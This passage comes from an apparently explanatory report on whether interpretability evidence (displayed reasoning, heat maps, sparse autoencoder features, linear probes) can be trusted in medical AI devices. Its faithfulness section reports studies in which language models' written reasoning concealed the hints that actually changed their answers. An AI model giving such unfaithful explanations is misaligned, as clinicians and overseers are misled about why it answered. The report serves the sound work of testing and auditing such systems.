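The workshop record describes model reasoning as showing "how the AI thinks". This implies that the stated reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer, but the OncoFlow case study does not report any test of that. Retrieval doesn't establish faithfulness either, because it shows which guideline passage went into the prompt, not whether the passage affected the answer.

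The MHRA's use of the term "faithfulness hallucination" could add to the confusion. In the SmartGuideline tests, it meant a broadly correct answer that cited a nonexistent source. At another Airlock workshop, it meant a correct answer outside the product's intended use. A manufacturer could report no faithfulness hallucinations in either sense without checking whether the reasoning its product displayed matched the model's computation.

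Researchers have tested this match by adding a bias to a model's prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two models multiple-choice questions with biased prompts. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the correct answer to every worked example was "A". Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

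Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better, but still performed poorly. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning disclosed that the hint had been used. It did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of honesty.

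DeepSeek R1 was also the best model in OncoFlow's extraction tests. The hints have an equivalent in cancer care, because a patient's notes may contain her consultant's plan. If the software repeats that plan and displays a series of steps based on NICE guidelines, the specialists will mistake the consultant's opinion for an independent second opinion.

Medical experiments support this. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues used a language model to rewrite exam-style medical questions with one fact removed or changed. They then estimated how much each fact influenced a model's answer and compared that with the facts its explanation cited. They tested three models and found explanations that misrepresented which clinical evidence had mattered.

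Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer should have chosen the new option, but accuracy fell in all six models, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. This suggests that some of the original correct answers came from recognising a familiar option rather than from the medical argument a reader would assume. The evidence is less direct, because the researchers did not compare the models' text with their computation, and an unfamiliar option might confuse a model that reasons well.

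A reasonable defence of displayed reasoning is that a hint offers an easy shortcut, and a model may depend more on its written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. The answers hardly ever changed on some tests but often changed on algebra problems. Written reasoning can also affect an answer only if the model writes it before the answer.

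All the models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may be more faithful, but a manufacturer can't assume so. Because faithfulness also varies between tasks, the manufacturer would have to test its own product on the task it performs.

### What a check from inside the model would have to show

Evidence from inside the model therefore has the same indirect role here as in Ruth Ellison's case. The manufacturer would use it to check that the sentences a clinician reads match what the model computed. Under BS/AAMI 34971, this check could count as one of the mitigations for an opaque system.

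Much of this work doesn't require access to the model's internals. OncoFlow's developers could change HER2 from positive to negative in the summary, delete the consultant's plan from the notes, or replace the retrieved guideline passage with an altered one, then run the software again. These tests are easy to run and should come first. Internal evidence becomes useful when they aren't enough, as might happen with Ruth's trimethoprim prescription, which could appear in several places in her record.

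Suppose the software displays this sentence: "The tumour is HER2-positive, so the guideline recommends adding trastuzumab." (Trastuzumab is a drug that targets HER2.) A convincing check would have to establish several things:

1. **The stated fact had the stated effect.** Analysts find the pattern of activations that represents HER2 status and switch it to negative without changing the text of the report. Trastuzumab should disappear from the suggestion. A random change of the same size should not have that effect.
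2. **The pattern means what the analysts think it means.** It should follow HER2 status across differently worded reports from different hospitals. If it really responds to the report template of one laboratory that sees many HER2-positive tumours, the sentence is wrong even though the intervention worked.
3. **The sentence leaves out nothing decisive.** The model might have used both the HER2 result and the consultant's plan. This is the hardest part, because analysts can confirm an influence more easily than they can rule out all the others.
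4. **The method can detect false explanations.** The developers should plant hints that change the answer but do not appear in the reasoning, and report how many the method finds. They should also report how often it raises a false alarm about a sound explanation.
5. **The result holds for patients in general.** If analysts checked 300 randomly chosen cases and found no mismatch, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the usual statistical rule. They would need separate figures for rare tumours, where OncoFlow's suggestions are least reliable.

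A pass would not show that the recommendation was medically correct, and the company would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the language model.

If the check failed, the company could still offer the tool without the displayed reasoning, showing only the patient summary, the guideline passage and the suggestion. The specialists could compare the three themselves, without a paragraph that might persuade them for the wrong reasons.

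## Heat maps in imaging software

Researchers have had longer to test heat maps than any other evidence from inside a model, because doctors had these coloured overlays on X-rays years before anyone traced a circuit in a language model. Software that analyses images can't use the US exemption, so no maker has had to show that a heat map satisfies Criterion 4. The maps are meant to help a doctor decide whether to believe a finding. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that clinics also use them for quality assurance when software reads chest X-rays.

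### From gradients to a coloured overlay

Suppose Ruth Ellison develops a cough, and software gives her chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia. The simplest heat map, called gradient saliency, shows a gradient for every pixel:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the pneumonia score. Each pixel has a gradient, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The toy network had two gradients, while an image 224 pixels square has about 50,000. As in the toy network, an input can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero.

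Pixel maps have another problem. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that the most detailed pixel-level methods gave almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Their alternative, Grad-CAM, works on convolutional networks, which slide many small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid showing where its pattern appears and how strongly. Grad-CAM uses the last set of these grids, because the patterns there are complex enough to be parts of objects and the grid still records where they are. It takes five steps:

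1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps, A¹, A² and so on.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score for the chosen finding, yᶜ, with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each map to get one importance weight for it: αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative totals with zero: Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ).
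5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image, colour it and lay it over the X-ray.

An invented example with two feature maps and four cells shows the fourth step. The first map responds to haze and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of −0.2.

| Cell | Haze | Rib edges | Weighted sum | Shown on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
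| Top right | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The top right cell contained some haze, but the map is blank there because the rib edges outweighed it. The bottom right cell counted against pneumonia and is blank too. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values to show only what supports the chosen finding, so a doctor looking at the overlay can't tell evidence against pneumonia from no evidence.

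The map is also coarse. In the networks they used, the last grid was 14 cells by 14, so on an X-ray 35 cm wide each cell would be 2.5 cm wide. The colours look smooth because the grid is enlarged. Software commonly rescales each map so that its highest value is the brightest red, however weak the evidence was.

### What cleared products display

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 104 AI products that help doctors interpret medical images, all cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. More products gave no explanation than gave any one kind, mainly because 59% were triage tools. These flag a suspicious scan so that a doctor reads it sooner, but they don't mark the image.

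Products that offered an explanation usually showed a location in the image. Five products described the finding in words such as "round", five gave measurements, and one retrieved similar cases from its training data. None showed how the image would have to change to reverse the result.

McNamara and colleagues count boxes and heat maps together, which is reasonable for a study of what doctors see on the screen. But a box is a detection model's answer, which it learned to give from marks that people drew, whereas a heat map is meant to show how a model reached its answer. The review therefore doesn't show how many cleared products display internal evidence, but the share is at most about two in five when triage tools are excluded.

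### Maps that ignored the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and redrew the map each time. This erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change greatly.

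Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

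For a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong answers and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which looked like a sensible explanation even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The medical equivalent would be a heat map that stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

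Later work makes it less certain which methods pass the weight test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. In its experiments on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. It also passed in Arun, Gaw and colleagues' *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which tested eight methods on chest X-rays. A method passed if scrambling the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Five methods failed on images of collapsed lungs and two on images of pneumonia.

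A maker therefore can't cite a passing result on bird photographs as evidence about mammograms, and has to run the check on its own product. Even then, passing shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. The map could still highlight the wrong part of the image.

### Comparisons with experts' outlines

Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with outlines and boxes marking the disease on each X-ray. They scored the maps from 0 to 1, with higher scores for covering more of the marked area and lower scores for highlighting areas outside it.

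| What produced the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier patients' outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average map in the second row is the same for every patient, whatever the X-ray shows, yet it beat seven of the eight methods on pneumonia. Grad-CAM did no better than the average map on collapsed lungs. XRAI, the best method in both columns, failed the weight test on both sets of images.

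A study of seven heat map methods, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022, reached a similar conclusion. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the study, which Pranav Rajpurkar led with Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps "are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

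Results can be much better on other tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines on 912 images. The average overlap (the area covered by both divided by the total area covered by either) was 0.72. Most misses were nodules under 3 mm or faint ones near the edge of the lung.

A low score in any of these comparisons may mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that the map is accurate and the model relied on the wrong part of the image. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline can't show which is true. If the purpose is just to show a doctor where the disease is, Arun and colleagues are right to recommend a network trained to mark it.

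### Models that relied on the wrong part of the image

*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a review of models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that many of the models used parts of the image outside the lungs, including the marker that identifies a portable X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the marker helps predict a bad outcome even though it shows nothing about the lungs. If a radiographer X-rayed Ruth at her bedside, a model like this might raise her score because of the marker.

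Such models can do well in ordinary tests. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from chest X-rays that the model had classified correctly, and 9% showed visible reliance on artefacts in the image. An accuracy test would count all of those cases as successes. Testing at another hospital may also miss the shortcut, since the sickest patients there also have their X-rays in bed. A University of Washington audit, quoted by HealthExec, found signs of shortcuts in models trained on data from one site and in models trained on data from several. Its researchers concluded that testing on outside data "alone may be insufficient to detect poorly behaved models".

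These audits damaged confidence in the models, but they are the best evidence in favour of heat maps. A coarse map is enough to show that a model is wrongly relying on the corner of an X-ray, because pneumonia cannot appear there, but it is much less helpful when the red patch is over the lung.

### False hope for individual decisions

This limit is central to *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021). Holm sets out their argument and replies to it in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023).

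A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that area did. Suppose Ruth's map is red over the lower right lung. Her radiologist sees haze there and assumes the software responded to it, when it may have responded to a skin fold or a wire. People tend to fill this "interpretability gap" with what they already believe, so the map can make a doctor more confident without justification.

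Ghassemi and colleagues would instead rely on rigorous validation in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, still recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

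Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a product can have both. They also reject the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate radiography machines because someone has to understand how complex equipment can fail. However, they largely concede the point about the interpretability gap for images. A single pixel has no medical meaning, but a glucose result does, so a doctor can judge whether the software should have relied on it. This would favour the lists on the Sepsis ImmunoScore's screen over a heat map.

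Holm argues that a simplified explanation can still be a real one. The ideal gas law leaves out a lot but still explains how gases behave. However, physicists know when the law works and roughly how wrong it is when it doesn't, and the tests on chest X-rays suggest that nobody knows this about heat maps. Holm accepts that explanation methods would have to meet the same standard as validated scientific models. He also suggests adding text that describes what the model found in the red area, which would help only if the text accurately reflected what the model did.

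His better argument is about treatment. If software recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, telling her that the software is usually right is not enough for a shared decision. That seems correct, but she needs to know why this operation is better for her than the alternatives, and a heat map wouldn't show that.

Ghassemi and colleagues are mostly right about individual heat maps, but their case for relying so heavily on validation is weaker. The COVID-19 models show that a model can rely on a shortcut and still do well in testing at a new site, and the validation that makers actually do falls short of the ideal. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found gaps in the testing behind FDA clearances and wrote that evidence of how well the devices generalise is lacking.

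### Four measures from FDA researchers

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a way to test explanations before doctors see them. All four authors work at the FDA, but the paper is research, not guidance. It has four measures:

- **Consistency:** whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly, for example through noise or a small movement by the patient.
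- **Plausibility:** how well the explanation matches what an expert would point to.
- **Fidelity:** another name for faithfulness.
- **Usefulness:** whether it helps a clinician do the task better or faster.

They demonstrated the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion in a known position. The detection network had been trained on lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breasts, and they tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes. They compared Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, two methods related to Grad-CAM. Eigen CAM shows the dominant pattern across the feature maps. Ablation CAM is a form of intervention, because it removes parts of the network and measures how much the prediction worsens.

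To test consistency, Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The maps fluctuated noticeably even while the network's accuracy held steady, although one of the rotations was large, at 50 degrees. Ablation CAM matched the true lesion positions much better. It also did better on fidelity, which they tested by randomising the weights and by blanking out the hottest region of the image. When they blanked out the region that Eigen CAM had marked, the network stayed about as accurate as before, so it can't have relied much on that region.

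They did not test whether heat maps are useful, which requires having clinicians use them. Such a test can easily mislead. In the lung cancer study with the 0.72 overlap, three radiologists read the scans without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they were seeing the same scans for the second time, which could account for some or all of the improvement.

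Lago and colleagues set no pass marks, leaving makers to justify their own for each application. They do require makers to test for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order, and only explanations that pass one stage go on to the next. This order saves clinicians' time and suits explanations meant for a doctor's screen, but an audit should test fidelity before plausibility. Otherwise, a map that faithfully shows a model relying on the portable marker would fail on plausibility, and nobody would test its fidelity. The paper gives a similar example, of a map that highlights patient information in the background of an image. A maker should treat an implausible map as a possible sign of a fault in the model and check the map's fidelity before discarding it.

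### Fixing the method in the filing

Each of these results is specific to one combination of network and heat map method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that makers should therefore name the method when they apply for authorisation.

They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's maps before and after a final round of training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The figures show how much the earlier and later maps overlapped, where 1 means the maps were identical.

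| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for each cell of the grid, while Grad-CAM++ weights whole feature maps in a more elaborate way than Grad-CAM does. InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 has the most stable ones under Grad-CAM++. All three networks were almost equally accurate, so a maker could choose whichever method made its product look more stable and leave the other result out of the filing.

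This kind of stability is probably not a virtue. Training changed the weights, and a faithful map should change if the network's reasons did. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 because it ignores the weights entirely. Elangovan and Ting used only correctly classified images, which rules out corrected mistakes as a cause of the changes. But a network can reach the same right answer in a new way, so their experiment can't show which of the two maps is more faithful.

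Their proposal for filings doesn't depend on that. They want makers to specify the heat-map method, regulators to monitor whether products on the market still use it, and any change of method to require new validation. At present, a maker might test its product with Grad-CAM and later switch to LayerCAM, and doctors would then see explanations no regulator has assessed. The filing should also fix the layer, the colour scale and any threshold, since each can change what appears in red. This wouldn't be difficult, because device makers already document and control changes to the model.

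A filing should also state what the map is meant to show. A comparison with radiologists' outlines could support a modest claim, such as "areas the doctor may wish to check again." Claiming that the map shows "the reason for this result" requires evidence that it faithfully reflects how the software reached that result. The AI Act's rule that instructions must be correct would require the same evidence.

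### What newer internal evidence can take from this

Selvaraju and colleagues published Grad-CAM in 2016. The main sanity checks followed two years later and the FDA researchers' framework nine years later, when heat maps were already in clinics. Developers of methods based on learned features and circuits could run equivalent tests before clinical use. They could apply their method to a network with scrambled weights and see whether it still produces a tidy, medically sensible account. They could also compare each explanation with a stock one that uses no information about the patient, like the average outline used for pneumonia. An explanation such as "haze in the lower lung" would fit many people with pneumonia, even though it may sound specific to Ruth.

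Learned features could give doctors a name for what the model found, which heat maps don't provide. A correct label closes the interpretability gap, but a wrong one may leave the doctor worse off than a red patch would, because the patch still has to be interpreted, while the word "consolidation" appears to be the answer. The label therefore needs its own test, on images that show haze without the features that usually accompany it, or those features without haze.

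Heat maps have been most useful to people auditing many images, who could see a model rely on the same marker or image corner in patient after patient. This is another reason to put newer evidence in the developer's and assessor's files first. The filing would have to specify more settings than it does for Grad-CAM, including the sparse autoencoder's size, the layers it covers and the rules for trimming an attribution graph. It would also have to show that a second team gets the same result with those settings.

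## Learned features in medical models, and a triage test of their use

Sparse autoencoders separate a model's activations into features, which an analyst can label with terms such as "fluid around the lung" or "recent antibiotic". These labels might provide the names that heat maps lack, but even a correctly labeled feature may have no effect on the model's answer.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

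At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each number is called a neuron. A model seems to use far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept, such as kidney disease or pregnancy, as a pattern across many neurons rather than in a single one, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because only a few concepts are relevant at any moment, so the patterns seldom interfere much.

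A toy layer with three neurons can store four facts about a patient this way. Each fact adds its own pattern to the neurons:

| Fact | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trimethoprim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital stay | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weak kidneys | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Penicillin allergy | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the layer gives Ruth Ellison's trimethoprim a strength of 3 and her hospital stay a strength of 1. The three neurons then read

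x = 3 × (1, 1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1, −1) = (4, 2, 2)

The 4 on neuron 1 means little by itself, because that neuron rises for two of the facts and falls for the other two.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the patterns

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the activation into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation.

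In the toy layer, the encoder multiplies the three readings by a fact's pattern, adds them up, divides by 4, adds 1 and replaces any negative result with zero:

- recent trimethoprim: (4 + 2 + 2)/4 + 1 = 3
- hospital stay: (4 − 2 − 2)/4 + 1 = 1
- weak kidneys: (−4 + 2 − 2)/4 + 1 = 0
- penicillin allergy: (−4 − 2 + 2)/4 + 1 = 0

Two of the four features are active, with the right strengths, and the decoder rebuilds (4, 2, 2) exactly.

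Nobody gives a real autoencoder the patterns. It learns them from a large number of activations, by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the usual formula:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version and c is the list of feature strengths. The squared term measures the rebuilding error. The other term is the sum of the strengths, weighted by α.

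Without the sparsity term, the toy autoencoder could wrongly indicate that Ruth has weak kidneys and an allergy. The four patterns add up to zero, so strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 would rebuild her activation as perfectly as the correct strengths do. With the sparsity term and an α of 0.1, the wrong strengths have a loss of 0.8 and the correct ones have a loss of 0.4, so training favours the correct ones. Some newer designs drop the sparsity term and keep only a set number of the strongest features.

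Real autoencoders never rebuild activations perfectly, and the part they miss can matter. Suppose the next patient has the same history as Ruth but also has weak kidneys, which the model represents with a strength of 1. The neuron values are (3, 3, 1). If the autoencoder never learned the kidney pattern because it was rare in the training data, it detects only the trimethoprim and the hospital stay. Its squared error is only about 12% of the activation's squared size, but it has missed the weak kidneys, which are the reason not to give this patient nitrofurantoin.

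### Who names the features

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name one, an analyst collects the text or images that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common.

Metzger and colleagues, most of whom work at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, expect physicians to do much of this. In their example, one physician might label a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" as "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack), while another might label it "unstable angina", a different diagnosis. They recommend keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how often reviewers agree. Each layer also needs its own autoencoder, which they estimate typically costs $1,000 to $4,000 in computing time to train.

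Their paper is a viewpoint without data, so it doesn't show how well any of this works. They sensibly call sparse autoencoders "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". But they also suggest showing clinicians the most important features, and letting physicians strengthen chosen features to make a model follow a guideline more closely. Both suggestions assume that the features affect the model's answer.

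Another language model can name a feature by reading examples that activate it and examples that don't, then writing a description. A good description should let a language model predict which new examples will activate the feature.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that doesn't use a list of features. The method trains one model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions become more informative as the rebuilding improves. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of numbered features, but they could still contain false details that make little difference to the rebuilt activation.

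### A chest X-ray model with few clear features

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) is a study of MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of the model's middle layer. An autoencoder four times larger reconstructed the activations better, but they chose the smaller one partly because naming features takes a lot of resources.

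GPT-4o described each feature from 50 examples, and the researchers tested each description on up to 200 others. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The clearest features included ones for chest tube placement, an abnormal aorta, and the use of "however" to introduce a possible problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted it could read X-rays, so some of the unclear features may respond to something in the images.

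Bouzid and colleagues then tried *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it writes to change its output. They added a feature's pattern to the activations at every word. If a feature represents fluid around the lung, strengthening it should add mentions of that fluid to the report and leave the rest unchanged.

Steering caused more unintended changes than intended ones. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed purely as intended, and across all tested features about 35% of reports did not change. One feature scored well (0.86) for the description "immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery". When the researchers strengthened it, one report newly described a collapsed lung and fluid on the left side but did not mention a telephone call.

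The telephone feature's name correctly described when the feature was active, but not its effect on the report. A doctor reading the name of a feature would probably assume it described both. A language model, not a radiologist, judged the steered reports, and the study did not test whether the features help anyone check a report.

Image models without a language component may be easier to break down. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) explained up to 94% of the variation in medical image models. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance on later tasks. A language model named these features too.

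### Prostate features that affect the grade

The best medical evidence for named features comes from prostate biopsies. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, using patterns 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the most aggressive. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activations of a pathology image model. The autoencoder left about 17% of the variance in those activations unexplained on the slides they used to select it.

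They trained the autoencoder further so that some features would match particular gland shapes, which three pathologists had outlined on each of 812 tissue samples. This meant the features didn't have to be named afterwards by looking at examples. The training produced 69 named features for six shapes, including cribriform glands, which look like a sieve and are associated with worse outcomes. The names transferred fairly well to biopsies from another hospital, where the cribriform features detected these glands with an area under the curve of 0.849, although the confidence interval was wide (0.723 to 0.984).

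Zafeiriou and colleagues tested whether the grade depended on the named features by setting them to zero before they were passed to the grading network. They compared the results with those from zeroing 20 equally large sets of unnamed features that were active about as often.

| Features removed | Change in that pattern's detections | Range for random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 3 (16 features) | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
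| Pattern 4 (34 features) | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| Pattern 5 (20 features) | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

These figures come from 100 test slides, and results on all 506 were similar. The random sets matched the named features in how often they were active but not in how strongly, so stronger activation may explain part of the difference, but the effects are too large and specific to dismiss.

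The test works so well because the grading network receives only the autoencoder's features, so removing a feature removes that information. In MAIRA-2, the autoencoder was added to a finished model that still used its full activations. A maker that wants reviewable features would do well to build them in from the start. This design lost little accuracy here. A matched network that received the original activations was slightly better at marking the patterns on familiar biopsies, but worse on patterns 4 and 5 at the other hospital.

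About half of the pattern 4 detections remained after the removal, so the network also used features that nobody has named. The names for comedonecrosis, a form of dead tissue inside the tumour, were also weak, since only one of the five features given that name was associated with it more closely than with anything else. On scans from one make of scanner, the system's grades agreed with three pathologists' grades almost as well as the pathologists agreed with each other, but agreement was lower on scans from another make. Pathologists supplied the outlines and reference grades, but none used the named features to grade a biopsy.

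### Whether trained features beat random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) question whether autoencoders find a model's real features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. This is worrying for medicine, where a rare condition may matter most.

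They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and how well the features could be used to edit facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

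This shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that trained features are meaningful, though it doesn't prove that the features are meaningless. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that better tests are hard to design because nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers have to use indirect measures. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) adds that a low rebuilding error does not directly show that features match meaningful concepts.

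The latest medical results are more encouraging, with some complications. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied an autoencoder to a model of patients' disease histories and left 0.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 67% for random features. On a measure of how well simple rules could reproduce a feature's activity, the autoencoder's features scored 0.699 and random features 0.220. But the model's own neurons, with a cut-off applied, scored 0.751, so single neurons in that model were apparently not so hard to interpret.

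Another objection is that training an autoencoder twice on the same data can produce substantially different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes other researchers' partial answer, that the unstable features carry little information and fall into groups that do reappear. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained or aligned their system seven times. Accuracy varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six shape maps, but ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 for the sixth, comedonecrosis. Pathologists' labels seem to make features more reproducible, at least for shapes that are common enough to label well.

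### The triage test: 400 cases and two models

*Interpretability without actionability* used a triage task to test whether evidence from inside a model could help correct dangerous mistakes. The task was to recognise when a patient's message or a note about the patient described a hazard that needed action, such as an allergic reaction or an unsafe combination of drugs.

The researchers used 400 cases, of which 144 contained a hazard. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians decided which cases were hazardous. Two models answered in free text, and a program searched their answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day".

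Steerling-8B, a language model built with 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%). Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

The researchers then trained *linear probes* on Qwen's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

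P(hazard) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is an offset and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The physicians' labels determine the weights. The best probe had an area under the curve of 0.982 on cases it had not trained on, so it nearly always scored a hazardous case above a harmless one.

The study calls the difference a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points, but this is too high. The figure comes from subtracting the share of hazards caught from an area under the curve, which is a different kind of measure. On plain accuracy, the probe was right in 96% of cases and Qwen in 70%. The phrase search also failed to count some good answers, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". An improved search raised Qwen's share of hazards caught to 73%, although Qwen still missed 39 hazards.

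The probe's score may also overstate how much Qwen had inferred about the patients. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that detected only whether the physician had written a case would have an area under the curve of about 0.83. The probe on the earliest layer, where the model had done little processing, already reached 0.964, so much of the signal could come from word choice.

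There is still a gap, but its size probably depends on the model and task. Qwen 2.5 7B is small and no longer recent. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested much stronger models on cancer decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, the models named the correct next step in their written reasoning but didn't follow it in their final decision.

### What each correction fixed and broke

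The researchers tried four ways of using the model's internals to correct its answers. For each, they counted how many previously missed hazards the model now caught and how many previously caught hazards it now missed.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards fixed | Earlier catches broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: turn off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: turn off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
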